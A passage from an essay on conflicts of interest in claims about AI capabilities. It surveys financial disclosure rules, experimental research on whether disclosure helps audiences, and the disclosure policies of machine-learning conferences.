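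FINRA also makes brokerages publish something like a track record. A report with a rating must give the percentages of all the firm's ratings that are "buy," "hold" and "sell," and the percentage of companies in each group that were recent banking clients. If 60% of a bank's "buy" companies are clients, compared with 10% of its "sell" companies, a reader has reason for caution even without knowing anything about the analyst's character. Once the firm has rated a company for a year, the report must also include a chart of the company's share price that marks every change of rating or price target.

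This partly answers Kassirer's complaint that readers don't know how to interpret a disclosed conflict. The equivalent for an AI forecaster would be a list of past predictions and their outcomes next to each new prediction.

Most of the rule, however, goes beyond disclosure:

- Investment bankers may not review an analyst's draft, supervise her or influence her pay.
- Nobody may retaliate against her for a negative report.
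- She may not help to pitch for banking business, or trade against her own recommendation.
- The committee that approves her pay has to consider how well her recommendations matched the later performance of the shares.

A stock analyst may let a company check parts of a draft report for factual errors, but she can't show it the summary, the rating or the price target. If she wants to change the rating after the company has seen the draft, she must justify the change in writing and get permission from her own firm's lawyers or compliance staff. The same rules could apply when an AI company reviews a report on its own model.

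Firms that break the rule can be fined. Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241* lists a $2.5 million penalty against Deutsche Bank for failures in disclosure and supervision.

### The settlement that ended in 2025

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, investment banks published glowing research on companies whose business they wanted. Twelve firms settled with regulators in 2003 and 2004, in a deal worth $875 million according to Roland (2025), *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement*. The firms had to build barriers between their analysts and bankers, pay for independent research and publish standard disclosures (Freshfields, *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement*).

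The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) records that the commission agreed on December 5, 2025 to end the last of those special obligations, and a federal court later approved. FINRA's rule and Regulation AC still apply. The main practical change is to everyday contact between analysts and bankers. The settlement often required a lawyer or compliance officer to sit in when they talked, while FINRA lets each firm write its own policies. The contacts restricted by the settlement included a banker silently listening to an analyst's call with a company's managers, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025).

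Arthur Levitt, a former chair of the SEC, warned in the *Wall Street Journal* that the change could corrupt analysts again. Cook replies in *Time to Move On* that FINRA's rule covers more than 250 firms outside the settlement. He also addresses Levitt's example of an analyst who improperly solicited business for a share offering planned in 2014. The settlement hadn't stopped analysts at several of the firms it covered from doing the same thing, and FINRA punished them under its ordinary rules.

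That is a fair point, but it shows only that the settlement failed in one case, and nobody can count the cases it prevented. Robert Cook is also FINRA's chief executive, so he is defending his own organization's rule.

The rule may soon get weaker. In *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*, Lofchie argues that regulators should go further in loosening the rules, because strict ones discourage firms from producing research at all. In October 2026 FINRA listed "streamline rules" for research among its priorities, but it had not yet filed a proposal to amend this rule.

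### Paid promotion

Unlike FINRA's rule and Regulation AC, which apply to brokerages and their staff, Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to anyone. It forbids publicizing a security in return for payment from the issuer, an underwriter, or a dealer without disclosing the payment and its amount. Payments of any size count, as do promises of future payment. The SEC can seek fines, and a willful violation is a crime.

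Kim Kardashian broke this law in 2021 when she promoted a crypto token on Instagram. Her post carried the hashtag "#ad" but did not mention that she had received $250,000. She settled with the SEC for $1.26 million in 2022, without admitting or denying its findings.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, expects people who endorse a product to disclose any "material connection" to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that might affect how much it trusts them. They don't have to say how much money they received, and for ordinary products "#ad" might be enough. The FTC's guides, last revised in 2023, define connections broadly, including family and personal relationships, free products and early access to a product. Early access matters in AI because developers often give writers and researchers a new model before its release.

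The guides explain how the FTC interprets the general ban on deceptive advertising, but they aren't themselves binding. The agency usually starts by ordering the company or endorser to stop. Fines tend to come later, if someone violates an order or a more specific rule.

### European investment recommendations

European Union law covers some people whom American rules miss. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation applies to professional analysts and to anyone else who directly proposes a particular investment decision in public, including an amateur who tells readers to buy a listed share. All of them must disclose every relationship or circumstance that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

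Professionals must also disclose any net position of more than 0.5% of the company's share capital, whether they gain from a rise or a fall in the price. They have to say if the company owns more than 5% of their firm, or if they have managed a share offering for it in the past 12 months. For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.5% is $5 billion, so most positions in it are covered only by the general duty.

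The same regulation treats some undisclosed interests as market manipulation. Someone who has bought shares may not voice an opinion about them or their issuer in the media and then profit from the effect on the price, unless they disclosed the conflict when they gave the opinion. National regulators enforce these laws. The maximum fine for an individual who breaches the disclosure rules must be at least €500,000.

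### Auditors

Auditors check companies' accounts, and American law bans many of their conflicts of interest outright. People who work on an audit can't own any shares in the client, and neither can their spouses or dependents. The restrictions are broad enough that the SEC had to consider whether an auditor's student loan from a client should count as a conflict, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Updating Auditor Independence Framework*.

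The law also requires a cooling-off period. If a member of the audit team becomes a senior financial officer at the client, the audit firm generally can't audit that company until a year has passed. Otherwise an auditor might go easy on a company that she hopes will hire her, or her old colleagues might go easy on her. Someone who moves from the client to the audit firm can't work on an audit of any period in which the client employed her. The job changes themselves are legal. If an auditor breaks the independence rules, the SEC can sanction the firm, and the company may need a new audit.

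Even this system leaves a large conflict, since the client chooses and pays the auditor. The SEC is also reviewing the rules. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reports that Kurt Hohl, the commission's chief accountant, suggested that the separate board that oversees auditors could rescind its own independence rules because they conflict with newer ones. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026) reports that he denied in June that the SEC wanted to weaken its standards.

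### One sentence, four speakers

Suppose a company listed on American and European stock exchanges releases a coding model, and four people say publicly that it can replace junior programmers.

**A bank analyst** writes the sentence in a report that rates the company's shares a "buy." Her husband owns $2,000 of them, and her bank managed a share offering for the company eight months ago. She must disclose both facts and certify that she believes what she wrote. But if she says the same sentence in a television interview about the job market and offers no opinion on the shares, she probably doesn't have to disclose either fact, because FINRA defines a public appearance as one in which an analyst gives a recommendation or opinion "concerning an equity security."

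**A paid promoter** posts the sentence on social media after the developer pays him $5,000. Under the FTC's guides, he must make clear that the developer paid him. If he adds that the shares are a bargain, Section 17(b) also requires him to state the amount. If a hedge fund that owns the shares had paid him instead, Section 17(b) wouldn't apply, because the fund is not the issuer, an underwriter or a dealer. General laws against fraud still might apply.

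**A medical-journal author** who earned $800 from a competing AI company 30 months ago includes the sentence in an article about hospital software. She should declare the payment on the ICMJE form, which has no minimum amount and on which authors are asked to define relevant interests broadly. If she also holds a Public Health Service grant, she doesn't need to tell her university about the payment, because it is too small and too old. The journal's form doesn't apply when she repeats the sentence on a podcast the next day.

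**An unpaid blogger** owns $50,000 of the company's shares and writes the sentence on his website. In the United States, none of these rules requires him to mention the shares, since he doesn't work for a brokerage and nobody paid him. He has no dealings with the developer, so the FTC is unlikely to treat his post as an advertisement. If the developer had given him early access to the model, he might have to disclose that, but not the shares. In the European Union, he would have to disclose the shares if he told readers to buy. The ban on manipulation could also apply if his post raised the price and he then sold.

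The blogger has the most money at stake in the claim and the fewest obligations to disclose it. American rules depend mainly on a person's job, who paid them and where the claim appears, so someone with a large financial interest may not have to disclose it under any of them. The rules also focus on securities and products, while the claim is about technology and jobs. A rule written for investors would not protect an employer who fires programmers because of the claim.

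### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must disclose or comply | Whom they tell | Threshold | Look-back period | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE form | Authors in medical journals | Journal and readers | None | 36 months; no limit for support of the work | Misconduct finding |
| PNAS policy | Authors, reviewers, editors | Journal; readers see authors' interests | Whatever others could reasonably see as an influence | 48 months | Sanctions, including a publishing ban |
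| Public Health Service rule | Researchers on its grants | University | Over $5,000; any equity in a private company | 12 months for payments | Review of the work; loss of funding |
| Open Payments | Drug and device makers | Government, then the public | $10 a payment or $100 a year, before inflation | Yearly reports | Fines |
| Heart guidelines | Panel members | Panel organizers and readers | Relevant ties, including to competitors | Usually 12 months | A relevant tie costs the member a vote |
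| Regulation AC | Brokerages and their analysts | Readers | Any pay related to the views expressed | None; includes future pay | Fines, suspension |
| FINRA Rule 2241 | Brokerages and their analysts | Readers and audiences | Any household stake; 1% for the firm | 12 months for client ties | Fines, suspension |
| Section 17(b) | Anyone paid to publicize a security | Audience | None | None; includes promised pay | Fines; prison if willful |
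| EU recommendation rules | Anyone who recommends a listed investment | Audience | Anything likely to impair objectivity; 0.5% for professionals | 12 months for services | Fines |
| Auditor independence | Audit firms and staff | Nobody: the rule bans the interest | Any direct stake | One-year cooling-off period | Sanctions; new audit |
| FTC guides | Endorsers and advertisers | Audience | A connection that might affect credibility | None stated | Orders, then fines |

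## Does disclosing a conflict help the audience?

Many disclosure rules in science and finance assume that people judge a claim better once they know about the speaker's interest. This requires listeners to estimate how much the interest influenced the claim and correct for it, and the disclosure must not create new problems. Experiments have found problems with each of these requirements. Disclosure worked much better when speakers could give up the interest instead of disclosing it.

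### Jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The researchers randomly assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be advisers or estimators, and showed them six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. They could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess.

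Some advisers also earned money when the estimator was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimator overshot the true value. In one group with this conflict, the estimators did not know about it, while in another, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told them that the adviser's pay depended on how high they guessed.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
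|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimator's guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, but estimators discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more than they had without disclosure, and that extra discounting could be due to chance. Their guesses therefore rose slightly, and their errors grew by about $1.50. They also earned less, although that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

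An adviser may exaggerate more after a warning for strategic reasons. If she expects the estimator to knock a few dollars off her suggestion, she can add a few dollars first. She may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning, an effect called moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

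Listeners discount too little partly because a number is hard to ignore once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. They warned some students that the figure came from someone who wanted a high answer, and others that it came from someone who wanted a low one. Students who saw the high figure still gave higher answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. Someone who hears that a model can do 90% of a programmer's job may likewise keep thinking of a number near 90% after learning who made the claim.

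One flaw in the coin experiment is that people tended to underestimate the value of the jars, which held $18.16 on average. An inflated suggestion therefore sometimes moved estimators closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up with a worse answer. The group that knew about the conflict guessed $18.14 on average, which was almost exactly right, even though the individual guesses were further off.

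Cain and his colleagues addressed this in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had a photo, a map and a list of each house's features, and they kept the same adviser for all four houses. Advisers with a conflict suggested prices about $31,000 above their private estimates when the conflict wasn't disclosed, and about $52,000 above when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. This time the estimators clearly responded to disclosure, going an average of $26,000 below the advice, compared with $11,000 without it. That wasn't enough to offset the higher advice, and they earned 87 cents a house with disclosure, compared with $1.37 without it.

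These advisers were anonymous and could mislead a stranger without consequences. A chief executive who mentions her shares before making a forecast has a reputation to protect, and her colleagues and rivals will hear her. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), ran a version of the coin experiment in which advisers had to worry about their reputations. They conclude that disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

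Some other experiments have had better results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Bias in medicine is usually harder to spot, and bias in claims about AI probably is too. But Cain doesn't think that disclosure generally backfires. He writes that two experiments can't establish that it does, and he expects disclosure to help people who often deal with conflicted advisers.

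### Pressure to follow the advice

A listener can distrust advice and follow it anyway. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired 120 advisers with strangers who had to choose between two lotteries for small prizes. One lottery was plainly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. In the groups with a conflict, the adviser won a prize only if the stranger picked the worse lottery. The stranger could see all the prizes before choosing.

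When the adviser disclosed the conflict, 76% of the strangers chose the worse lottery, compared with 42% when the adviser did not. With larger prizes the gap widened, to 75% with disclosure and 30% without. People who received bad advice with a disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable turning it down. The researchers think these people heard "I get a prize if you choose B" as a request for a favor.

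The source of the disclosure mattered too. In a later experiment, everyone learned about the conflict, and 77% chose the worse lottery when the adviser disclosed it. That fell to 60% when the organizers disclosed it instead, and to 43% when the organizers also said that the adviser didn't know about the disclosure. Privacy also helped. In another experiment, 71% of people who had received a disclosure chose the worse lottery in front of their adviser, but only 41% stuck with it after the adviser left.

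*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) describes four further experiments, which suggest that after a disclosure, people fear that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation of bias.

Someone reading a company's blog post feels little of this pressure. It is more likely to arise in person, such as when an AI company's scientist briefs a legislator or a founder demonstrates a product to a journalist. The experiments suggest that it would help if someone else explained the speaker's interest in advance and the listener made up her mind afterward.

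Disclosure can also make people trust a speaker more. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, which made the blogger more persuasive. The effect was weaker among readers who stopped to think about the disclosure. This could be especially a problem in AI, where "I work at OpenAI" is both a disclosure and a credential. Some of the extra trust would be deserved, so readers have to consider both the speaker's knowledge and their interest.

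Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, reviews these effects and argues that policy should shift from revealing conflicts to resolving them.

### Doctors and peer reviewers

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published a randomized study of how experts respond to funding disclosures. They gave 269 American internists summaries of invented trials of made-up drugs, and varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary said about its funding.

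Internists said they were 32% less likely to prescribe a drug if industry had funded the trial than if the summary named no funder, according to MDedge's *Just say no industry sponsored studies*. They were about half as willing to prescribe it as when the National Institutes of Health had funded the trial. Industry funding reduced their willingness to prescribe almost as much as low rather than medium rigor did (36%), and it did so whether the trial was rigorous or not.

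NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) explains that the internists knew the trials were fictional and the study was about funding disclosures. They may therefore have answered as they thought a careful doctor should. Other experiments with doctors found less evidence that disclosure affects their judgment. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomized study of Dutch psychiatrists, found no link between disclosed industry funding and how reliable or relevant they judged a fictional trial to be. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions, though its sample of 354 was too small to rule out a modest one.

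The most realistic test took place at a working journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which doesn't normally show reviewers the authors' disclosures. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) studied 1,480 papers submitted to the journal. For each paper, some reviewers received the disclosures and others didn't. The study covered 3,041 reviews by 838 people.

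On a five-point scale of overall quality, papers averaged 2.74 from reviewers who saw the disclosures and 2.70 from those who did not. For papers whose authors declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the disclosure and 2.85 without it. That small difference could be due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect. The study was easily large enough to detect a difference of 0.4 points, about what the journal's editors had said would change their decision on a paper.

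Of the reviewers who had received a disclosure, 78% remembered it. Reviewers also said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked 221 of them whether the disclosure had affected their written report, 81% answered "not at all."

This result is weaker evidence against disclosure than it appears. Only 115 of the 525 papers with a declared conflict reported commercial funding. Many of the others reported money from governments, charities or universities, which gives a reviewer little reason to mark a paper down. Scores for the commercially funded papers did not change either, but there were too few of these papers to rule out a small effect.

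Reviewers also had the full paper. If they could judge the methods directly, they might have learned little more from knowing the authors' interests. A reader of a company's announcement often has only a score and a few sentences about how the company got it, so she should give the company's interest more weight.

### Large and small investors

The stock market provides evidence about people who risk their own money. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) examined trading on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts made recommendations. Large trades came mostly from institutions and small ones from individuals. Large traders did not react unusually to "buy" recommendations. They sold after "hold" recommendations, treating them as bad news, which is sensible when analysts rarely write "sell."

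Small traders took analysts' recommendations literally, buying on "buy" and doing nothing on "hold." They treated independent analysts the same as those with ties to the company, whereas large traders discounted positive recommendations more heavily when the analyst had such ties. Small traders' portfolios did worse as a result.

This was not an experiment in disclosure, and the two groups differ in much more than skill. Institutions can pay for their own research and may also hear things that the public doesn't. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) cites earlier research which found that analysts pass useful information to fund managers through social networks. An AI company's biggest customers have similar advantages. They can run long trials of a new model and question the people who built it, while a small business may have only the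 announcement.

### Giving up the conflict

In most of these experiments, advisers could not avoid the conflict, but Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) let them choose whether to accept it. The adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in. The other player saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate that number.

The researchers first gave 97 advisers a conflict that they couldn't avoid, and disclosure made their advice worse, as it had with the coins. On average, the advice was 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 too high with it.

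In the second experiment, 101 new advisers chose between earning $5 if the other player was accurate and $10 if the other player overshot by at least 100 dots. When nobody would learn of their choice, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and 35% of players got within ten dots of the right answer, up from 14%.

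A third experiment, with 248 advisers, found the same pattern. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was mandatory. Those who accepted it gave advice that was about 145 dots too high in both groups. Disclosure therefore did not make conflicted advisers more honest, but it helped because fewer advisers had a conflict.

Voluntary disclosure worked almost as well, with 24% accepting the conflict. But the researchers told the other player whenever an adviser had declined to disclose. Outside the laboratory, people often don't notice a missing disclosure or draw the right conclusion from it. Sah and Loewenstein mention research showing that films released without advance screenings for critics earn more than films with bad reviews. A blog post about an AI model probably benefits from the same inattention when it omits a statement of interests.

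The evidence is mixed on whether disclosure laws lead people to drop their conflicts. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites a study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs. But the federal law on payments to doctors had little effect on the average payment, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had been accepting less than $100 and rose for those accepting more.

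Disclosure may be most effective at discouraging conflicts that people can easily avoid. An academic might turn down a $500 consulting fee from an AI company so that she doesn't have to disclose it. An employee with $5 million in shares is much less likely to sell them for that reason, and a company can't give up its interest in its own model.

### When disclosure is likely to work

If a speaker keeps a conflicting interest, the audience has to correct for it. Cain expects experienced repeat players, such as institutional investors, lawyers and managers in government agencies, to do this best. Knowing the subject isn't enough. The reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* were experts in medicine but had received no guidance on what to do about a conflict, and John and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this. A machine-learning professor may likewise understand a benchmark well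 but not know how much to discount a developer's account of its own results.

The audience also needs to know how large the interest is and in which direction it could bias the author. Cain quotes a statement by the brokerage Charles Schwab that the firm, its employees and its consultants "may have" positions in the companies it discusses. An investor learns almost nothing from this because it covers almost every possibility. It would be much more useful to state that an author owns $200,000 of Google shares and would gain if Google's models sold well.

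Even stating the direction of a conflict might not be enough. The notes in the coin experiment did that, but they did not give the usual size of the exaggeration. If estimators had known that advisers paid this way typically added about $7, they could have subtracted $7. Advisers might have responded by adding more, so the figure would need updating, but estimators would have had an initial estimate of the exaggeration.

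People also need another source of information. An estimator who rejected her adviser's suggestion had only a ten-second glimpse of a jar to rely on, which helps explain why guesses became more scattered after disclosure. Outside the laboratory, people seldom seek a second opinion, because it takes time and money and might offend the first adviser. A legislator who doubts a claim about an unreleased AI model may be able to ask only the developer's other employees.

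These conditions come from experiments on coins, houses, lotteries and drugs, and from stock trades. Applying them to capability claims seems reasonable, but any effect could be much larger or smaller.

### The danger of discounting too much

The concern in most of these studies is that people discount too little. Kesselheim and his colleagues worried about the reverse, since the doctors they studied discounted large, well-designed trials merely because industry had paid for them. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes their view that a trial's rigor, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility." Kesselheim warned that such skepticism could slow improvements in patient care.

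The *New England Journal of Medicine* also published a piece praising the doctors, who had a point. It makes sense to discount a company's trial somewhat even when it looks excellent, because the company may have withheld others that failed. The discount should shrink as more of the process becomes visible, for example when outsiders reproduce a company's benchmark score.

A reader who had dismissed everyone with a stake in AI would also have thrown out the company leaders' forecasts, which did well.

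The loss also grows with the number of sources a reader ignores. In the invented example from the beginning, a claim from a speaker with a stake doubled the odds that a model had some capability, which raised the probability from 30% to 46%. If three such speakers make the same claim and their mistakes are unrelated, the odds double three times, from 3 to 7 up to 24 to 7, and the probability rises to 77%. A reader who ignores all three stays at 30%. But if the three are colleagues repeating the result of a single internal test, their claims are little more evidence than one claim, and the probability should stay close to 46%.

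## What do machine-learning papers and benchmarks disclose?

Readers can take a conflict of interest into account only if they know about it. In machine learning, that depends largely on where a paper appears. Researchers publish mostly at conferences, so the disclosure forms that medical journals use don't apply to them. The largest general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Language researchers publish mainly through the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the ACL conference and several others, including EMNLP. All of these organizations have policies that mention authors' conflicts of interest, but only NeurIPS and ICML require authors to tell readers about them.

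### What conferences ask authors

NeurIPS has the most detailed rule. Its *Funding Transparency Statement* requires the published version of a paper to list any outside support the work received in the 36 months before submission, including donated hardware, cloud computing and help with programming. The paper must also list the authors' other financial relationships from the same period that people could think influenced it, "regardless of the amount of compensation." Examples include part-time jobs, sabbaticals at companies, lecture fees, travel support and a paid seat on a start-up's advisory board. NeurIPS already had a nearly identical rule in 2020.

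None of the examples involves shares or options. An author who owns shares in an AI company might decide that they count as a financial relationship, or that they don't because the examples are all jobs, payments or gifts.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* tells authors to disclose, when they submit a paper, any substantive conflict of interest that people could reasonably think influenced the work. Its example is a company funding research that evaluates or promotes its own product, as happens with many papers about AI models. Only the program chairs and an integrity chair see these disclosures. ICML hides authors' identities from reviewers, and funding details could reveal who the authors are. If ICML accepts the paper, the final version must briefly summarize the relevant conflicts and sources of financial support. The rule has no look-back period or minimum amount, so authors have to judge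 for themselves whether, for example, a consulting job four years ago still matters.

Hiding this information from reviewers probably does little harm. In the experiment at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reviewers who saw authors' interests gave almost the same scores as reviewers who didn't. ICML's chairs can also pass on limited details if they think reviewers need them.

*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) requires authors to "confidentially disclose" relevant affiliations and relationships when they submit a paper, but does not require them to tell readers. Authors may name their funders in the acknowledgments but don't have to. An author who used a chatbot to draft a section must say so in the acknowledgments, but only has to tell the organizers about having consulted for the chatbot's maker.

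The ACL could easily add a question about financial interests to the responsible research checklist that authors already complete. It decided to resume publishing the answers for papers accepted in 2025. ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for the ACL's conferences, requires the checklist and also rejects papers without a limitations section.

ICLR leaves disclosure up to authors. Its guidelines for the 2027 conference recommend an ethics statement for papers that raise ethical concerns, and list conflicts of interest and sponsorship among the possible topics. The guidelines do require a separate statement on the use of AI tools.

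| Venue | Is disclosure required? | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Yes, in the final version | Readers |
| ICML | Yes, at submission and in the final version | A few organizers first, then readers in summary |
| ACL conferences | Yes, at submission | Organizers, in confidence |
| ICLR | No, only suggested | Reviewers and readers, if the authors choose to disclose |

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) considers the options open to conferences in computer science generally, including a stricter one of refusing papers whose authors have certain financial interests. It also cautions that conferences may want companies to submit papers about their products, because peer review lets outsiders check the claims. If every conference refused a company's papers, the company could still publish the same claims on its blog.

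FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has asked for much more than NeurIPS does. In 2022 it asked authors to disclose patent applications they were still drafting, royalties, and fees for consulting, speaking and expert testimony. It told them to list a relationship if they were in doubt, and assured them that a disclosure "does not indicate a bias."

### Preprints and general journals

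Many machine-learning papers first reach the public through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without peer review. Its *Policies for Format Requirements* call for complete references, an author list and single-spaced text, and forbid advertisements and highlighted text. They don't call for a statement of who paid for the work.

NeurIPS requires a disclosure statement only after it has accepted a paper. Authors can post the paper on arXiv months earlier, so journalists and investors may have read it and moved on before the statement appears. If the authors never submit the paper to a conference, they may never have to write a statement.

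General science journals usually ask for more disclosure. The Royal Society's *Authorship and competing interests*, which covers the British academy's journals, counts shares as a competing interest, along with recent, current and expected jobs with any organization that could gain or lose financially from the paper. A researcher who expects to join an AI company would therefore have to declare this if she wrote about the company's model. The NeurIPS rule covers money promised to an author but does not mention expected jobs.

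*Nature* and *Science* also require authors to declare competing interests. The philosopher Patrick Lin compared the two journals' policies in a comment on O'Connor and Callender (2026), *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. He found that *Science* asks about political, religious and ideological beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication, which none of the machine-learning conferences does. But he found that neither journal mentions travel support, which NeurIPS includes in its examples.

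### Rules about who reviews whom

Most of what machine-learning conferences call conflict-of-interest policy is meant to stop people from reviewing papers by their friends and colleagues, not to tell readers about an author's interests. Under the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, authors and reviewers use OpenReview, the website that manages the reviews, to list their employers from the past three years, along with relatives, close friends, doctoral advisers and recent coauthors. The website then hides each paper from any reviewer who has a listed connection to its authors. ICML has similar rules.

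These rules prevent favoritism, but they cover ties between people and not ties to products. If Google employees submit a paper showing that their model writes better code than OpenAI's, the rules stop other Google employees from reviewing it. They would not stop an OpenAI employee, who might want the paper to fail, or a professor who owns Google shares but has never worked there. The panels that write heart guidelines would count both ties as conflicts, because their rules cover competitors and shares.

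As a side effect, the system lets readers look up where each author has worked. The employment history in an OpenReview profile is public, and NeurIPS tells authors to include part-time consulting and sabbaticals. But the profile doesn't cover shares or speaking fees, and somebody who downloads a paper from arXiv is unlikely to look up its authors' profiles.

### What the title page leaves out

NeurIPS doesn't make authors declare a company already listed as their primary affiliation. This seems reasonable, since the company's name is at the top of the paper. But an affiliation only shows where somebody works, not most of the other ways they could have a stake in a company.

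In an invented example, a paper finds that a company's new model writes better code than four rivals. The lead author works for the company and owns $4 million of its shares. One coauthor is a professor whom the company paid $60,000 for consulting last year. The other coauthor, also at a university, left the company four years ago and kept shares now worth $500,000. The title page lists one company employee and two academics, so readers could easily assume that the academics provided an independent check on the employee's work.

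If the paper appeared at NeurIPS, the employee would not have to add anything. The professor would have to name the company he consulted for, but not say how much it paid him. The former employee's job ended too long ago to count, and she might or might not mention her shares, depending on how she read the rule. At ICML, all three should probably disclose their interests, though a brief summary might reduce the shares to "two authors have financial ties to the company." The ACL would know about the interests but would not publish them. At ICLR, the authors could decide whether to disclose anything.

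Readers generally know that employees of AI companies tend to own shares, so making every employee say so would mostly add boilerplate. But the size of the stake still matters, because a 1% rise in the share price is worth $40,000 to the lead author and perhaps $200 to a colleague who joined last month. Readers also wouldn't know that the two academics have a stake, because nothing on the title page suggests it.

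### Counting company authors

Affiliations are the easiest way to measure industry's role in AI research because researchers can count them automatically. Bosten and Kleinberg collected papers that ACL venues published from 2000 to 2024, and had 58,687 left after removing damaged files and papers with missing or unreadable affiliations. They sorted the authors' affiliations by searching for brand names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH."

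Overall, 27.65% of the papers had at least one author with an industry affiliation. The share stayed below 25% between 2002 and 2018, rose to a peak of 36% in 2022, and was still over a third in 2024. Company authors were most common at the most prestigious conferences, appearing on 35% of papers at EMNLP and 32% at the main ACL conference, compared with 18% at workshops. This might mean that companies do better work, that they prefer famous venues, or both.

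Only 1,574 of the papers came from companies alone. About 90% of the papers with a company author also had authors from elsewhere, so mixed authorship, as on the invented coding paper, is the usual form of industry involvement in this field.

Bosten and Kleinberg count every industry affiliation as a conflict of interest. This misses professors who consult for companies, own shares in them or take their grants. It also includes company employees whose research has no obvious bearing on what their employer sells, such as a car-parts engineer who studies Finnish grammar. Their count doesn't measure whether any paper is biased, and they don't claim that it does.

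Some researchers find it odd that the ACL doesn't require authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement, when the same authors must provide one to publish in a journal. They suggest a short statement or a checkbox at submission. Since the ACL's ethics policy already calls for confidential disclosure, a checkbox would help readers only if the ACL published the answers.

### Searching for undisclosed ties

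Counting affiliations can't show how many authors have ties they don't mention. Finding those requires investigating authors one by one, as Ahn and colleagues did for drug trials. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West, O'Connor and colleagues did this for prominent studies of social media. Some of the companies that own social media platforms, including Meta and Google, are also among the largest AI developers.

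UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) reports that only one in five of the papers studied disclosed any tie to industry, but the researchers found ties for half of all the papers. A reader who relied on the disclosures would have missed about 60% of the papers with ties. When the researchers also looked at the ties of editors and reviewers, they concluded that only about one in five papers was likely to have been independent of industry from start to finish.

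Some authors who disclosed no ties probably broke no rule. Bak-Coleman and colleagues blame both weak disclosure norms and failures to follow existing policies. They also can't tell whether industry ties make researchers prominent or prominent researchers attract industry offers, so the figures may not apply to less famous work. However, they checked every tie by hand and could count only the ties they found, so they regard their estimates as a lower bound.

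The study also found that papers with industry ties were more likely to focus on particular topics. Either influence or selection could explain this.

Nobody appears to have done a comparable audit of papers about AI capabilities. The closest is *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2021 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, who looked up the funding of computer-science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The philosopher Craig Callender, who recommends the paper, warns that it is dated and that its dataset is "super small." It also covers funding over professors' careers, so it can't show how often they left a relevant tie out of a paper.

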